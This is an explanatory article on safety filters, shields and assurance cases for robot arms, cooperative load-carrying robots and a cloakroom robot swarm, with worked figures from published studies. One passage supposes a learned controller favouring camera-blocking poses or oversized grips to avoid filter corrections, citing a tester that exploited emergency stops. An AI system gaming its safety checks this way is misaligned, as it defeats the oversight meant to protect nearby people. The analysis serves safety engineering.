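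The team tested two versions on a UR10e, an industrial arm hung from the ceiling and given a continuous pick-and-place task. A camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, and a radar sensor checked the person's position. The simpler version only corrected the arm's acceleration, so the arm could swerve off its path. The other version could also slow the arm along its path and limited how far it could stray. The baseline was conventional speed and separation monitoring, which kept the arm on its path and only slowed or stopped it. Each controller ran for 15,000 simulated seconds (just over four hours) with the same recorded human movements.

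| | Conventional monitoring | Filter only | Filter with slowing along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed laps | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Planned points reached | 100% | 63% | 93% |
| Average share of planned speed | 15% | not applicable | 81% |

The version that slowed along the path ran about a fifth slower than planned, compared with 85 per cent slower under conventional monitoring. The simpler filter completed the most laps, but it missed more than a third of the points, and its evasive movements took the arm into the operator's space.

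Most of this gain seems to come from a different assumption about the person's speed. The baseline assumes that the person is always approaching at 1.6 m/s, so with the team's figures it limits the arm to 0.56 m/s at a distance of 1 m. If the person were standing still and the same formula used their true speed of zero, the limit would be 1.60 m/s.

The more optimistic assumption leaves a smaller margin if the person suddenly starts moving. An arm moving at 1 m/s towards a person who is standing still needs 0.35 m to stop, so the new function allows a distance of 0.60 m, while the baseline would require 1.48 m. If the person then steps forward with an acceleration of 3 m/s², the two collide after about 0.42 s, with the arm still moving at 0.3 m/s, even if it starts braking as soon as the person moves. Raising C to 0.45 m would be just enough to prevent this collision, but would reduce productivity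 somewhat.

Parma and colleagues don't report how often the arm broke the limit, although they used safety violations as a criterion when tuning the controllers. They show part of a test on the real arm in which h fell below zero as the person approached quickly. In some of these moments the arm was still moving towards the person because it couldn't reverse fast enough. It braked and then backed away. Parma and colleagues call this state potentially hazardous and suggest a larger C.

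They also conclude that the method mathematically guarantees safety, which is too strong. The guarantee applies only while the optimisation has a solution and the computer finds it in time. If there is no solution, the program brakes as hard as it can. If the computer is late, the program repeats the previous command, which happened in 0.0004 per cent of cycles, or about once every eight minutes. Both are reasonable emergency measures, but neither guarantees that h stays above zero.

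The controller inside this filter was a conventional path-following program. The same conditions would apply to a learned controller, but the experiment doesn't show how one would respond to being corrected.

### A verified stop for every step

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) of the Technical University of Munich count the robot as safe if it comes to a complete stop before a person can touch it. Their filter, which they call a shield, ensures that the robot can always make such a stop.

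The learned controller sets a new target for the arm every 200 milliseconds, and the shield runs every 4 milliseconds. Each time, the shield plans one short step towards the target, followed by a complete stop. It calculates the space the arm would sweep through and the space any part of the person could reach in the same time, assuming that nobody moves faster than 2 m/s. If the two don't overlap, the arm takes the step; otherwise, it carries out the stop verified one step earlier. The arm starts at rest and never takes a step without a verified stop to follow, so it can always stop safely.

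In simulation, a robot arm on a table learned to reach random targets while a recorded person walked up and worked with a wrench. About 20 per cent of episodes ended in a dangerous collision without the shield, and none did with it. Both controllers reached about 65 per cent of their targets. In a second task, the person blocked the direct route. The unshielded controller still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training, while the shielded one learned to go around the person. Both tasks used the same single recording of a person, with varied positions and starting times.

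About 10 per cent of the shielded episodes in the first task ended with the person walking into the stationary arm. The shield's definition of safety allows this, as does that of speed and separation monitoring. Its guarantee can therefore hold when somebody walks in at 1.6 m/s, where the simple barrier function would require the arm to retreat.

A later version, described in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), allows gentle contact by limiting the arm's kinetic energy according to the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the person could be trapped. The shield treats trapping as possible wherever a body part could be between the arm and a solid object on its map. When the tool is a thin sheet, the limit for contact with a hand is 0.9 joules if the hand is free and 0.11 joules if it could be trapped.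 An arm with an effective mass of 15 kg could therefore move at up to 0.35 m/s near a free hand, but only 0.12 m/s near one that might be trapped.

The team recorded six people doing five tasks and calculated how much of the planned path a robot arm would have covered beside them. An arm that stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 m of its base would have covered 6.8 per cent, compared with 59.2 per cent for one with the 2022 type of shield and 92.6 per cent for one with the new shield. The people in the recordings had worked beside a stationary robot, but a test with a moving arm gave similar results, 93.7 per cent with the new shield and 55.9 per cent with the 2022 type. In collisions with a force-measuring device, all measurements stayed within their limits for the four tool shapes and five body parts.

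### Learned controllers that leave familiar ground

A filter can make a learned controller fail by moving the robot into situations that the controller's training did not include. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues studied this problem in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), using a small vision-language-action model and diffusion policies, which are networks that turn random numbers step by step into a short sequence of movements. Their filter brakes the arm but keeps it on the path the controller chose. They also left speed out of the controller's inputs, so that braking would not produce inputs unlike those in the training data.

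A real robot arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand and put a fork into a mouth. In the feeding trials that were counted, the mouth was a cut-out in a printed face. Without the filter, the arm broke its safety limits in every trial, for 56 per cent of the time on average. With the filter, it never broke them, and it completed 80 per cent of the trials, compared with 79 per cent without. Breaking a limit meant moving too fast where contact was possible, not necessarily hitting anyone.

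In the sorting task, the team also tried a filter based on a control barrier function. The success rate fell to 43 per cent because the filter often pushed the arm into positions missing from the demonstrations, and the controller could not recover. The filter and the controller thus produced emergent behaviour within a single robot. Parma and colleagues' limit on straying should reduce the problem, but these experiments did not test it with a learned controller.

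### The argument that filtering is enough

The case for relying on a filter has four premises:

1. Nobody comes to harm while the cell stays within the stated limits.
2. The sensors show where the robot and the people are, within a known error.
3. The model predicts how they will move, within a known error.
4. From every permitted state, some command keeps the cell within the limits, and the filter finds it in time.

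If all four premises are true, the cell stays within its limits after every command and nobody is harmed. None of the premises is about how the controller works, so the conclusion holds even when the controller behaves in ways nobody has predicted.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves two results about a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone. An action is safe if every state it could lead to belongs to the largest set of states in which the robot can remain safe for ever. If training starts inside this set, the robot never leaves it, whatever the learning algorithm tries. The best controller trained with the filter also performs as well in the long run as the best safe controller.

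The proof assumes that a perfect filter exists. According to Oh and colleagues, exact methods for calculating one don't scale beyond six continuous dimensions, and a six-joint arm has twelve, a position and a speed for each joint. They therefore used approximate filters in their experiments with a simulated car. A filter that relied on a trained network's estimate of safety let some violations through. Another filter, which simulated the car's next movements and checked that it could still stop, let none through in either task. *FAITH* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation. Because its filter is learned, its safety proof does not guarantee the behaviour of the controller it deploys.

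### Harm within the limits

At the steel bench, a shield that accounts for trapping would slow the arm near the vice, provided the vice is on the shield's map. It would do so even if nobody had foreseen that the arm would shove the plate. This is better protection than a fixed speed limit based on hand-overs in open space.

The sharp edge is harder to guard against. An engineer can configure the shield for a thin sheet, which makes the arm move more slowly, but Thumm and colleagues assume that people do not actively move into harmful contact. That assumption excludes a worker who grips the edge. These filters also do not prevent a dropped plate, because they limit the arm's movement but do not stop the gripper from opening.

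A robot can harm people without touching them. An arm that always brakes at the last permitted moment, for example, could satisfy every distance limit and still frighten the person beside it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) names stress, mental workload and a feeling of being unsafe as risks of working with robots. Only one of the 20 studies reviewed measured how safe people felt.

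Engineers can add a limit for each harm they think of. The limit then protects against every behaviour that would break it, including behaviours they did not foresee.

### Errors in sensing and prediction

Engineers usually compensate for imperfect sensors with a larger margin. If a camera is off by 5 cm and its picture is 0.1 s old, a person walking at 1.6 m/s could be 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21 m closer than measured. A filter can add this to the minimum distance and its guarantee will still hold, but the addition would use up most of the 0.25 m that Parma and colleagues allowed.

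A margin doesn't help if the sensors miss the person. As *Physical AI* points out, a robot can block its own camera's view of an object when it reaches. The filter can treat every hidden area as possibly occupied, but then the arm stops far more often. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) mentions this option for a simulated mobile robot, but its shield received the exact position of every obstacle instead. In the collision tests of the 2024 shield, the researchers entered the position of the body part by hand, so the tests support the calculation of speed and energy but not the tracking of people.

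Safety filters are also limited by how well they predict a robot's movement. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, put a filter around a learned controller for a small drone. The filter needs an upper bound on the difference between the predicted and actual movement. The largest difference on the real drone was 0.127, but there were many outliers, so the team set the bound at 0.052. This made the filter less cautious, but the drone had already exceeded the bound on which the guarantee depends.

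A learned controller can make these errors more likely, even though the argument for filtering leaves the controller out. It may pick up a long plate at one end, so that the plate sticks out 40 cm beyond the filter's model of the arm. It may also favour positions where the arm blocks the camera, if training rewards it for avoiding corrections and the filter treats hidden areas as empty. None of these studies reports such a case, but the simulated tester that learned to exploit emergency stops shows that training can find shortcuts of this kind. Engineers therefore can't assume that sensor and model errors are independent of the controller.

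### When no safe command exists

A verified stop resolves most of the objections to the fourth premise. The arm only has to stop in time, and the shield checks before every step that it can. It therefore doesn't need to outrun anybody, and two people on opposite sides don't create contradictory demands.

A shield that stops the robot as its backup works only if standing still is safe. In one of Thumm, Pelat and Althoff's simulated tasks, touching the wrong button counted as a violation, and a button could become wrong while the robot was already touching it. Stopping did not help, so the team left the buttons out of the shield. Stopping is also not enough when an arm has trapped a finger, or when two robots carry one load and one can't safely stop without the other. The backup manoeuvre can be something else, such as opening the gripper or moving back along the path, but engineers then have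 to prove that it is safe from every state in which the robot might need it.

### Controllers that depend on their filter

A learned controller may receive no penalty for an unsafe command if a filter corrects the command before anything goes wrong. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) therefore argues that filters prevent a controller from learning to avoid unsafe behaviour by itself. To measure this effect in the drone experiment, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained controllers to fly a figure of eight in simulation, penalising them in proportion to the square of each correction. They then scored each controller out of 250, with and without the filter.

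| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the controllers flew best with the filter and almost completely failed without it. With a larger penalty, their scores no longer depended on the filter. But every controller broke the safety limits when the filter was off, so a good score without the filter is not evidence that a controller is safe.

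Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) goes further and treats the controllers' dependence on the filter as useful. Its controllers learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. This approach calls for the same filter in training and in use. A workshop that later replaced a sensor or changed α would have a different filter, and could no longer rely on tests of the controller with the old one.

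A controller's dependence on its safety filter is consistent with the argument for filtering, but it makes the failure of any premise more serious. In a simulated task beside a person, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff found that their shield had to stop the arm in 2.5 per cent of steps, or about 10 times in a 400-step episode. If a sensor fault made the shield miss one in 1,000 of these stops, it would miss one every 100 episodes on average. Not every miss would cause a collision, but the same fault would create far fewer chances of injury if the controller rarely needed the shield.

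The team cut the stops to about 0.25 per cent of steps by replacing risky commands before they triggered a stop. This made the movement smoother, but the replacements rely on the same measurements as the shield, so a faulty sensor could make both fail. To measure how much a controller depends on its filter, engineers have to run it in simulation with the filter switched off and count the violations. In the working cell they can also log every correction, since a sudden rise in corrections would indicate that the controller, the sensors or the people had started to behave differently.

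## Two robots carrying one load

When two robot arms work side by side, an error in one arm's position only changes the gap between them, and a safety function can stop either arm without stopping the other. Mobile robots that share a floor can also stop individually. Under the control law in *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014), one robot can brake for any length of time and the others still avoid it.

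Two arms that hold the same steel plate cannot move independently. If one arm moves a few millimetres too far, the plate exerts a force on the other arm and on anyone steadying the plate. Both arms may still be within their speed and distance limits, so a filter that checks only those limits would not react.

### Forces that do not move the load

Suppose the arms hold a plate at its two ends. The left arm pushes to the right with 60 N and the right arm pushes to the left with 40 N. Counting forces to the right as positive, we can split the pair of forces into two parts:

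(60, −40) = (10, 10) + (50, −50)

The part (10, 10) adds up to 20 N and moves the plate. The part (50, −50), called the internal force, adds up to zero, so it squeezes the plate without moving it.

For the general case, engineers use a grasp matrix G, which converts the forces and torques at all the grips, h, into their combined effect on the load's centre of mass, h_O:

h_O = G h

An internal force is any h_int for which

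G h_int = 0

For the two arms on a line, G is simply (1 1). In three dimensions it has one block for each grip i:

G_i = [ I  0 ; [r_i]×  I ]

Here I is the identity matrix, the semicolon separates two rows, and r_i is the vector from the centre of mass to grip i. The term [r_i]× turns a force at the grip into a torque about the centre of mass. Two firm grips exert six force components and six torque components in all, but only six combinations of these affect the load's motion. The other six are internal and squeeze, stretch, bend or twist the load. With N firm grips there are 6(N − 1) internal combinations.

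*Cooperative Manipulation via Internal Force Regulation* (Verginis, Zelazo and Dimarogonas, 2019) points out that internal forces can damage the load. These forces are also hard to detect. A camera tracking the plate can't detect them because they don't change how the plate moves. One arm's force sensor can't identify them on its own either, since a reading of 60 N could come from accelerating the plate or from squeezing it.

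The split also depends on the convention for dividing the moving force between the arms. The example gives each arm half, but if the left arm is supposed to provide 15 N of the 20 N, the same readings mean an internal force of 45 N. Verginis and colleagues object that most earlier methods assume such a division without showing that the real internal forces will follow it. An engineer who sets a limit on internal force therefore has to state how it is calculated.

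### Four millimetres of disagreement

An arm under position control behaves roughly like a spring. If something pushes it away from its commanded position, it pushes back with a force proportional to the distance. Two equal arms of stiffness k that hold a rigid plate act like two springs in series, with a combined stiffness of k/2. If their commanded positions disagree by a distance δ along the plate, the internal force is

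F = (k/2) δ

| | Soft arms, 5,000 N/m each | Stiff arms, 200,000 N/m each |
|---|---|---|
| Positions disagree by 4 mm | 10 N | 400 N |
| One arm stops, the other travels 25 mm further | 62.5 N | 2,500 N |

Such disagreements are normal. *Superimposed force/torque-control of cooperating robots* (Spiller and Verl, 2010) describes how industrial robots build up "massive forces and torques" in the workpiece even after engineers have calibrated them to each other, because position errors are inevitable. A force of 400 N is nearly three times the limit for a trapped hand, for example between the plate and a gripper.

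Many grippers would slip well before the force reached 2,500 N. A gripper that closes with 140 N on a plate with a friction coefficient of 0.5 can resist about 2 × 0.5 × 140 = 140 N along the plate. Above that force the plate slips, which limits the internal force, but the robots may drop the load. Clamps bolted to the plate would hold, and the two stiff arms would then store about 31 joules, roughly 60 times the energy that the contact limits allow the tissue of a hand to absorb.

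### Stopping both arms together

At 0.25 m/s, an arm covers 25 mm in a tenth of a second. If a scanner detects a worker near the left arm and stops only that arm, the right arm can produce the forces in the table's last row within that tenth of a second. A stop that is safe for one robot can therefore be unsafe for the pair, and so can a safety filter that slows only one arm. Each arm would pass its own test, because the failure occurs only when they hold something together.

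Robot manufacturers have long known about this problem. *Emergency stop line connection*, a page in the manual for Hyundai's Hi5 controller, explains how it arises. Cooperating robots monitor one another over a communication link, so when one makes an emergency stop, the other stops too. But the hardware signal that stops the first robot takes priority over communication, and the robots end up out of position. The manual tells users to wire the emergency stops of all the robots into a single circuit. For handling a shared load, it also requires a floating mount, a joint with some play that absorbs the remaining misalignment.

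KUKA's RoboTeam software links up to four robots, for example to carry large sheets of glass. If any robot makes an emergency stop, the whole group brakes in step and stays on the planned path. A separate safety bus carries the signals. In the system ABB (2004) introduced, coordinated robots have to start and stop at the same time. The controller records each robot's path, so that after a fault the robots can retreat together the way they came. According to ABB's *Application manual* (2018), an error in one robot's program during synchronised movement also halts the others until somebody resolves it.

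Coordinated braking needs power and working controllers. Standards distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once, a category 1 stop keeps the power on until the robot has come to rest, and a category 2 stop leaves it on afterwards while the safety system checks that the robot stays still. KUKA's coordinated stop belongs to category 1. The most serious faults, those in the safety-related part of the control system, require a category 0 stop, in which each arm brakes mechanically and nothing coordinates the two.

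Using robots from different manufacturers adds to the difficulty. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compared three robots and found that their stops did not exactly match the standard's categories or one another. Suppose one arm stops within 150 mm and its partner within 170 mm. Both distances may be acceptable for keeping the arms away from people, but the 20 mm difference would put 50 N on the plate with soft arms and 2,000 N with stiff ones. An integrator has to measure this difference with the load attached, because it can't be determined from stopping distances measured for each arm separately.

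Sometimes the robots should move away from a person instead of stopping. Lippi and Marino (2021), in *Safety in human-multi robot collaborative scenarios*, simulated three arms on mobile bases carrying loads between conveyors. When a person comes near, the robots first slow down together along their path. If that isn't enough, robots that aren't sharing an object can each evade the person separately, but robots holding a rigid object together must move as a formation, keeping their relative positions. In the simulation, the team slowed for about 11 seconds as it approached an operator, and later moved aside for six seconds when the operator crossed its path.

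Lippi and Marino measure safety by adding up scores for every part of every arm. If the threshold for the total is low, two distant arms could offset one that is dangerously close. They derive a threshold high enough to guarantee a minimum distance, but it rises with the number and length of the arms, so large teams have to be very cautious. The guarantee also no longer holds when slowing down isn't enough and the robots start to evade.

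### Softer arms and a cap on the squeeze

The table suggests making the arms soft. In compliant control, also called impedance control, software makes the arm respond to an outside force f as if it were a mass on a spring with a damper:

M ẍ + D ẋ + K x = f

Here x is the distance from the commanded position, and engineers choose the mass M, the damping D and the stiffness K. A low K keeps the internal force small when the two arms' commanded positions don't match.

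Soft arms position the load less accurately than stiff ones. The two arms support the plate's weight in parallel, so their stiffnesses add up. If the plate is 5 kg heavier than the controller expects, the extra 49 N makes soft arms with a combined stiffness of 10,000 N/m sag by 4.9 mm, while stiff arms sag by only 0.12 mm. A few millimetres hardly matter when moving a plate but ruin a milled part. *Precise Collaborative Robotics*, a data sheet from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) on milling and bending metal with two coupled robots, lists the robots' low stiffness and the sharing of load between them as obstacles.

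Spiller and Verl kept the stiff position control and added a correction based on force measurements. They tested it on two industrial robots and reported that the pair could move as fast as before and no longer needed a free-moving bearing between robot and workpiece.

A controller can also cap the internal force directly. In *Time-Optimal Cooperative Manipulation of Heavy Objects with Dual-Arm Robots* (Dio, Graichen and Völz, 2026), two KUKA arms, each rated for 7 kg, carried a 16 kg load along a fast path. One computer controlled both arms and solved two optimisation problems a thousand times a second. It first computed the motion closest to the plan that kept joint torques within their limits and internal force within 30 N in each direction. Many combinations of grip forces could produce that motion, so it then chose one that kept forces and torques low. The load strayed at most 6 mm from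 its planned position.

The calculated internal force reached its limit during the experiment, so the limit affected the result. But the program calculates this force from a model, and early in the motion the torques deviated slightly from the plan, which caused an error in the internal force. The method also assumes a tight grip and a known load. Because the load exceeds the combined rating of both arms, neither could be expected to hold it alone if the other let go.

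Like a safety filter, such a cap could also work with a learned controller. The controller would output a target position for the plate, and the program would keep the squeeze below 30 N. This would prevent any unexpected behaviour from straining the load, provided the grips hold and the model is right. It would not stop the arms from tilting a tray of loose parts or lowering a plate onto someone's foot. Dio and colleagues did not test this combination, because their robots followed a planned path.

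### Learned controllers that lift together

Most experiments with learned controllers for joint handling give each robot its own controller and train the controllers together in simulation, using multi-agent reinforcement learning. During training, a separate network that estimates how well the team is doing may use information from all the robots. After training, each robot relies on its own measurements.

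In *DeReCo* (Shibata, Sota and colleagues, 2026), two Toyota robots had to grasp a long object from a table and lift it level to a set height. The team trained the controllers in 512 parallel simulations, using objects of three shapes that weighed between 0.2 and 1.0 kg. At first the controllers received each object's shape, mass and friction. The team then trained a network to infer this information from a robot's own observations, and retrained the controllers to work with the inferred values.

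An attempt counted as successful if the object ended within 10 cm of its target, however hard the robots squeezed it. The controllers succeeded in 91 per cent of simulated attempts with familiar shapes and 80 per cent with new ones. With real robots and two new objects, they succeeded in five of five attempts with a board and four of five with a frame. A simpler learned controller failed all ten attempts, and the frame tipped over after being lifted.

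Shibata and colleagues give no forces in newtons and no safety guarantee. The robots' force signal records only whether the force on a finger has risen, fallen or stayed about the same since the previous step, so steady squeezes of 10 N and 400 N would produce the same signal. Neither object fell in the ten attempts with the better controllers, but ten attempts are too few to rule out even a drop rate of one in four at 95 per cent confidence.

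Pandit, Shrestha and Fern (2025), in *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport*, attempted a harder task. Each of their four-legged robots has an arm that ends in a flat pad, so the robots have to pinch the load between them and lift it by friction. The researchers trained two robots in 2,048 parallel simulations, first to pinch, then to lift and finally to move. The reward compares points on each robot with where they would be if the robot were rigidly attached to the load. In simulation, controllers trained in pairs also worked in teams of up to ten. Teams of two, three and four real robots carried light objects.

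The robots lift in sync without exchanging messages, and nobody programmed the timing of their forces. A common signal helps them by starting a five-second clock on each robot. The robots failed to learn to lift together when they were trained without a shared evaluation.

This coordination is useful, but the experiments don't establish that it is safe. Training penalises tilting and sudden acceleration of the load, which discourages them but doesn't rule them out. Larger teams can also strain a load in more ways. Two firm grips have six internal combinations of force and ten have 54, so a team of ten may carry a box successfully while squeezing it in ways that no pair could.

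Other strategies emerge before the robots lift the load. In *Shape Formation for the Cooperative Transportation of Arbitrary Objects* (2026), robots learn to spread out beneath an unevenly weighted object, without being assigned positions, so that each bears part of the load. Spreading the load evenly should make overloading less likely, but the study covers only the formation, not the carrying.

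Robots with learned controllers can also head for different goals. *CoLF* (2026) trained two robots as leader and follower and tested them in five real settings, with five attempts in each. In three of the settings, the robots could easily pick different goals, such as different chairs in a room with several identical ones. The leader-follower controllers succeeded more often in those three settings than the best comparison method. If two robots with a firm grip on one load made this mistake, the mismatch between their positions would soon be far more than 4 mm.

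### What the proofs assume

Proofs about joint handling usually show that the system is stable, meaning that errors die away after a disturbance, or that certain quantities stay within limits. Verginis and colleagues prove how robots must share the total force for the internal force to be zero. *Planning and Control of Uncertain Cooperative Mobile Manipulator-Endowed Systems under Temporal-Logic Tasks* (2023) applies the same kind of result to a standard controller that also guarantees the load follows its path. Both results assume rigid grips. Adaptive controllers can estimate an unknown load during operation, but according to Shibata and colleagues, methods with such guarantees generally assume that each robot is rigidly attached to the load.

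Communication delay matters because a correction based on old measurements can make an error worse. Suppose one arm gives way at a speed of g times the internal force, and the force reading arrives T seconds late. The disagreement δ then follows

dδ/dt = −g (k/2) δ(t − T)

and dies away only if

g (k/2) T < π/2

If the arm gives way at 1 mm/s per newton, soft arms remain stable with delays of up to 630 ms, but stiff arms only up to 16 ms. Stability does not limit the peak force, so a stable pair of stiff arms that starts with a 4 mm mismatch still begins with a force of 400 N.

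If messages stop altogether, the delay has no bound and the proof no longer applies. A common remedy is for each arm to stop by itself after a timeout. If one arm has stopped and its partner continues at 0.25 m/s until a 20-millisecond timeout expires, the partner travels another 5 mm before it starts to brake. This adds 12.5 N with soft arms and 500 N with stiff ones. Dio and colleagues avoid messages between separate controllers by running both arms from one computer, but a fault in that computer would affect both arms. Pandit and colleagues' robots have no messages to lose while carrying, but they also have no channel for a coordinated stop.

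A slipping grip invalidates the grasp matrix, because r_i changes and the grip no longer transmits every force. For robots that pinch a load, the internal force also needs a lower limit. Two pads that hold a 5 kg box with a friction coefficient of 0.5 must each press with at least

49 / (2 × 0.5) = 49 N

If the two robots press on the box with 80 N, the force can fall by 31 N before the box slips. Soft arms can move 12 mm apart before this happens, but stiff arms can move only 0.3 mm. With stiff arms, a robot that backs away from a person, as some safety filters require, would therefore drop the box almost immediately. Dio and colleagues note that their formulation is unsuitable for friction limits of this kind.

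### When a person joins the lift

A person who takes hold of the load adds a force h_p that the robots don't control:

h_O = G h + G_p h_p

A controller that leaves out the last term will attribute the person's force to something else, such as the weight of the load. Suppose two robots hold a 10 kg box by pressing on opposite sides. They estimate its weight and squeeze 50% harder than that weight requires. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, they need a squeeze of 98 N to hold the box alone. When a worker helps by lifting with 49 N, the box seems to weigh 5 kg, so the robots reduce their squeeze to 73.5 N. The box then falls when the worker lets go, even though the robots worked as designed, the worker did nothing wrong and the estimate of the vertical force was correct.

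*PAINT* (Cao, An and colleagues, 2026) includes the partner's force from the start. Its legged robots infer the force without a force sensor, from the positions, speeds and commands of the arm's joints. This works because any joint torque that the arm's own motion and weight do not explain must come from outside. In simulation, the team first trained a controller that received the true force, with pushes of up to 40 N and turning moments of up to 10 Nm, and then trained a second controller to estimate the force and imitate the first. The reward trains the robot to walk in the direction of the push, at a speed proportional to the push's strength.

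The team trained one robot at a time and then put the same controller on several robots without retraining, so the robots cooperate through the load they carry. This worked in simulation and with real robots. The team designed the controller to follow either a person or another robot, and a robot that yields to a push is less likely to crush someone. But the training only rewards the robot for following its partner and does not guarantee a limit on force.

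Because of the grasp matrix, the estimate also misses forces that cancel out. If two people push on opposite ends of a box with 40 N each, a robot holding the box detects no push, even if one of them has a hand caught against it. A person who trips and drags the box along produces much the same signal as one who wants the robot to follow, though the force may be far greater than the 40 N used in training. A three-position switch on the box, which stops the robots when the person lets go or clenches their hand, would deal with many such falls, provided it stops all the robots together.

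## A robot swarm in a public cloakroom

Robots that aren't carrying something together can still get in each other's way. In a robot swarm, many simple robots each decide what to do next from what they sense nearby, without a central controller, and the group's behaviour emerges from these local decisions. Engineers normally treat emergent behaviour as a bug, but swarm designers want it, as Winfield, Swana and colleagues point out in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (2025). An assurance case for a swarm can therefore rule out only the harmful forms of emergence.

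*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts AMLAS, the guidance on machine-learning components, into a process for building such a case. It treats interaction between robots, rather than learning, as the source of complexity. Its example is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at events with 50 to 10,000 people. Each robot, about 25 cm across, drives under a carrier that holds somebody's belongings, lifts it and takes it to storage or back to the owner. The robot senses its immediate surroundings with cameras and laser distance sensors and exchanges data only with robots within 5 m, so no robot has the positions of all the others. The cloakroom is imaginary, but Jones, Milner and colleagues (2022) had already used the robots to find, collect and deposit five carriers without central control.

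### From a stuck wheel to a blocked exit

A single robot can do little damage on impact. The requirements limit its weight to 3 kg and its load to 2 kg, so at 0.25 m/s it has less than 0.16 joules of kinetic energy, under a third of what the contact limits allow a hand to absorb. It could still trip somebody, but a group of robots blocking an exit is a more serious hazard.

AERoS traces how a fault in one robot affects its neighbours and then the whole group. *Applying the "SOTEC" framework of sociotechnical risk analysis* (Winter, Downer and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of the same cloakroom, describes how this might happen. If a motor fails, the robot stops in a passage. Other robots give way to it, so the passage fills up and people can't get through either. If the upward-facing camera fails, a robot may act as if it were carrying a container and take precedence over robots that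 really are. If a robot loses communication, its neighbours misjudge its position, which leads to collisions and jams.

In all these cases, the working robots behave as designed. Giving way is sensible when the other robot is moving, but it makes a jam worse when that robot has stopped permanently. Winter and colleagues suggest that neighbouring robots could push the stuck robot to a safe place and alert the operators.

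They also object to treating failure as a chain that starts with one broken robot. Abeywickrama and colleagues themselves call their chain a simplification. An analyst who starts from broken parts could easily overlook a jam among working robots that reach a narrow passage together. This objection applies less to the requirements in AERoS than to its hazard analysis, because a limit on the number of stationary robots holds whatever made them stop.

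### Six stages of evidence

| Stage | What the engineers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Identify hazards of the group and describe the robots, their surroundings and the intended behaviour | Safety requirements for the whole swarm |
| Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable limits, with and without faults | Numerical limits, expert review, simulation results |
| Data | Decide what tests must cover and what each robot may know | Test environments, measures, a log of assumptions |
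| Modelling the behaviour | Find rules for single robots that produce the intended group behaviour | Development log, internal test results |
| Verification | Check the behaviour against each requirement | Verification log |
| Deployment | Install the software on the robots and test them in realistic conditions | Log of expected differences between tests and use, results of integration tests |

At each stage, the engineers also fill in a template for an argument that links the evidence to a safety claim. The six completed arguments make up the assurance case. If the engineers find a problem at a later stage, they revise the earlier stages.

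The data stage covers more than training data. For example, it specifies that a delivery counts only when all four feet of the box are inside the delivery zone and no robot is touching the box. It also limits each robot to 2 GB of stored information and to data from robots within 5 m. Without such limits, a designer could easily produce a swarm that works in simulation because every robot has information that no real robot could have.

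Modelling the behaviour is difficult because engineers want the group to behave in a certain way but can program only the individual robots. They can write the rules by hand, copy them from nature or evolve them with a program that varies the rules over many generations and keeps the best. The Bristol robots use both hand-written and evolved rules. The evolved controllers are learned by trial and error, but they are behaviour trees, which engineers can read much more easily than neural networks.

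### Limits with numbers

AERoS includes more than 30 example requirements for the cloakroom. The most important for public safety are these:

| Measure | Without faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions at more than 0.5 m/s | Fewer than 1 a day | Fewer than 2 a day |
| Robots stationary outside the delivery site | Less than 10% of the swarm | Number rises by less than 10% if 10% of robots lose all communication |
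| Times any robot comes within 2 m of a person, for the whole swarm | Fewer than 10 in 1,000 s | Fewer than 20 in 1,000 s |
| Speed within 3 m of an attendee | Below 0.25 m/s | No separate limit |
| Speed within 2 m of a trained worker | Below 0.5 m/s | No separate limit |

A robot counts as stationary once it has not moved for more than 10 seconds.

A robot can't keep to the speed limit near attendees using only its own sensors. The robots can travel at 2 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s², a robot takes 0.44 s and 0.49 m to slow from that speed to 0.25 m/s, and an attendee walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 0.70 m in that time. To slow down by the time the attendee is 3 m away, the robot has to start braking at 4.2 m, but its laser sensors reach only 3 m. Another requirement fills this gap by restricting the swarm to places where people carry devices that identify their location, such as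 phones with Bluetooth. The assurance case therefore doesn't cover a child without a phone, who could still be in the cloakroom.

Some of the limits are hard to reconcile with the task. If every returned coat brings a robot within 2 m of its owner, the swarm can return at most nine coats in 1,000 seconds. Fifty people would wait up to an hour and a half, and 10,000 people almost 13 days. Adding robots would not help, because the limit applies to the whole swarm.

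Other limits are almost impossible to test. One allows high-impact collisions to increase by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If collisions occur independently, engineers would need to count about five million of them, both with and without the fault, to tell such a small increase from chance. At fewer than one collision a day, they would have to simulate more than five million days. An absolute limit, such as the one on collisions during faulty operation, is much more practical to test.

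### A simulated room of 4 m by 4 m

Abeywickrama and colleagues had an expert in safety-critical systems review the requirements. They then validated the requirements in Gazebo, a physics simulator, using a replica of their 4 m by 4 m laboratory. They left out only the requirement that people must carry location devices. They report no collision counts or other figures from the simulation, so it provides little evidence of how well the swarm stayed within its limits.

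The room is also too small to test some of the requirements properly. Its corners are 2.83 m from the centre, so if an attendee stood there, every robot would already have to be moving at less than 0.25 m/s. Engineers could not observe whether a robot arriving at full speed slows down in time.

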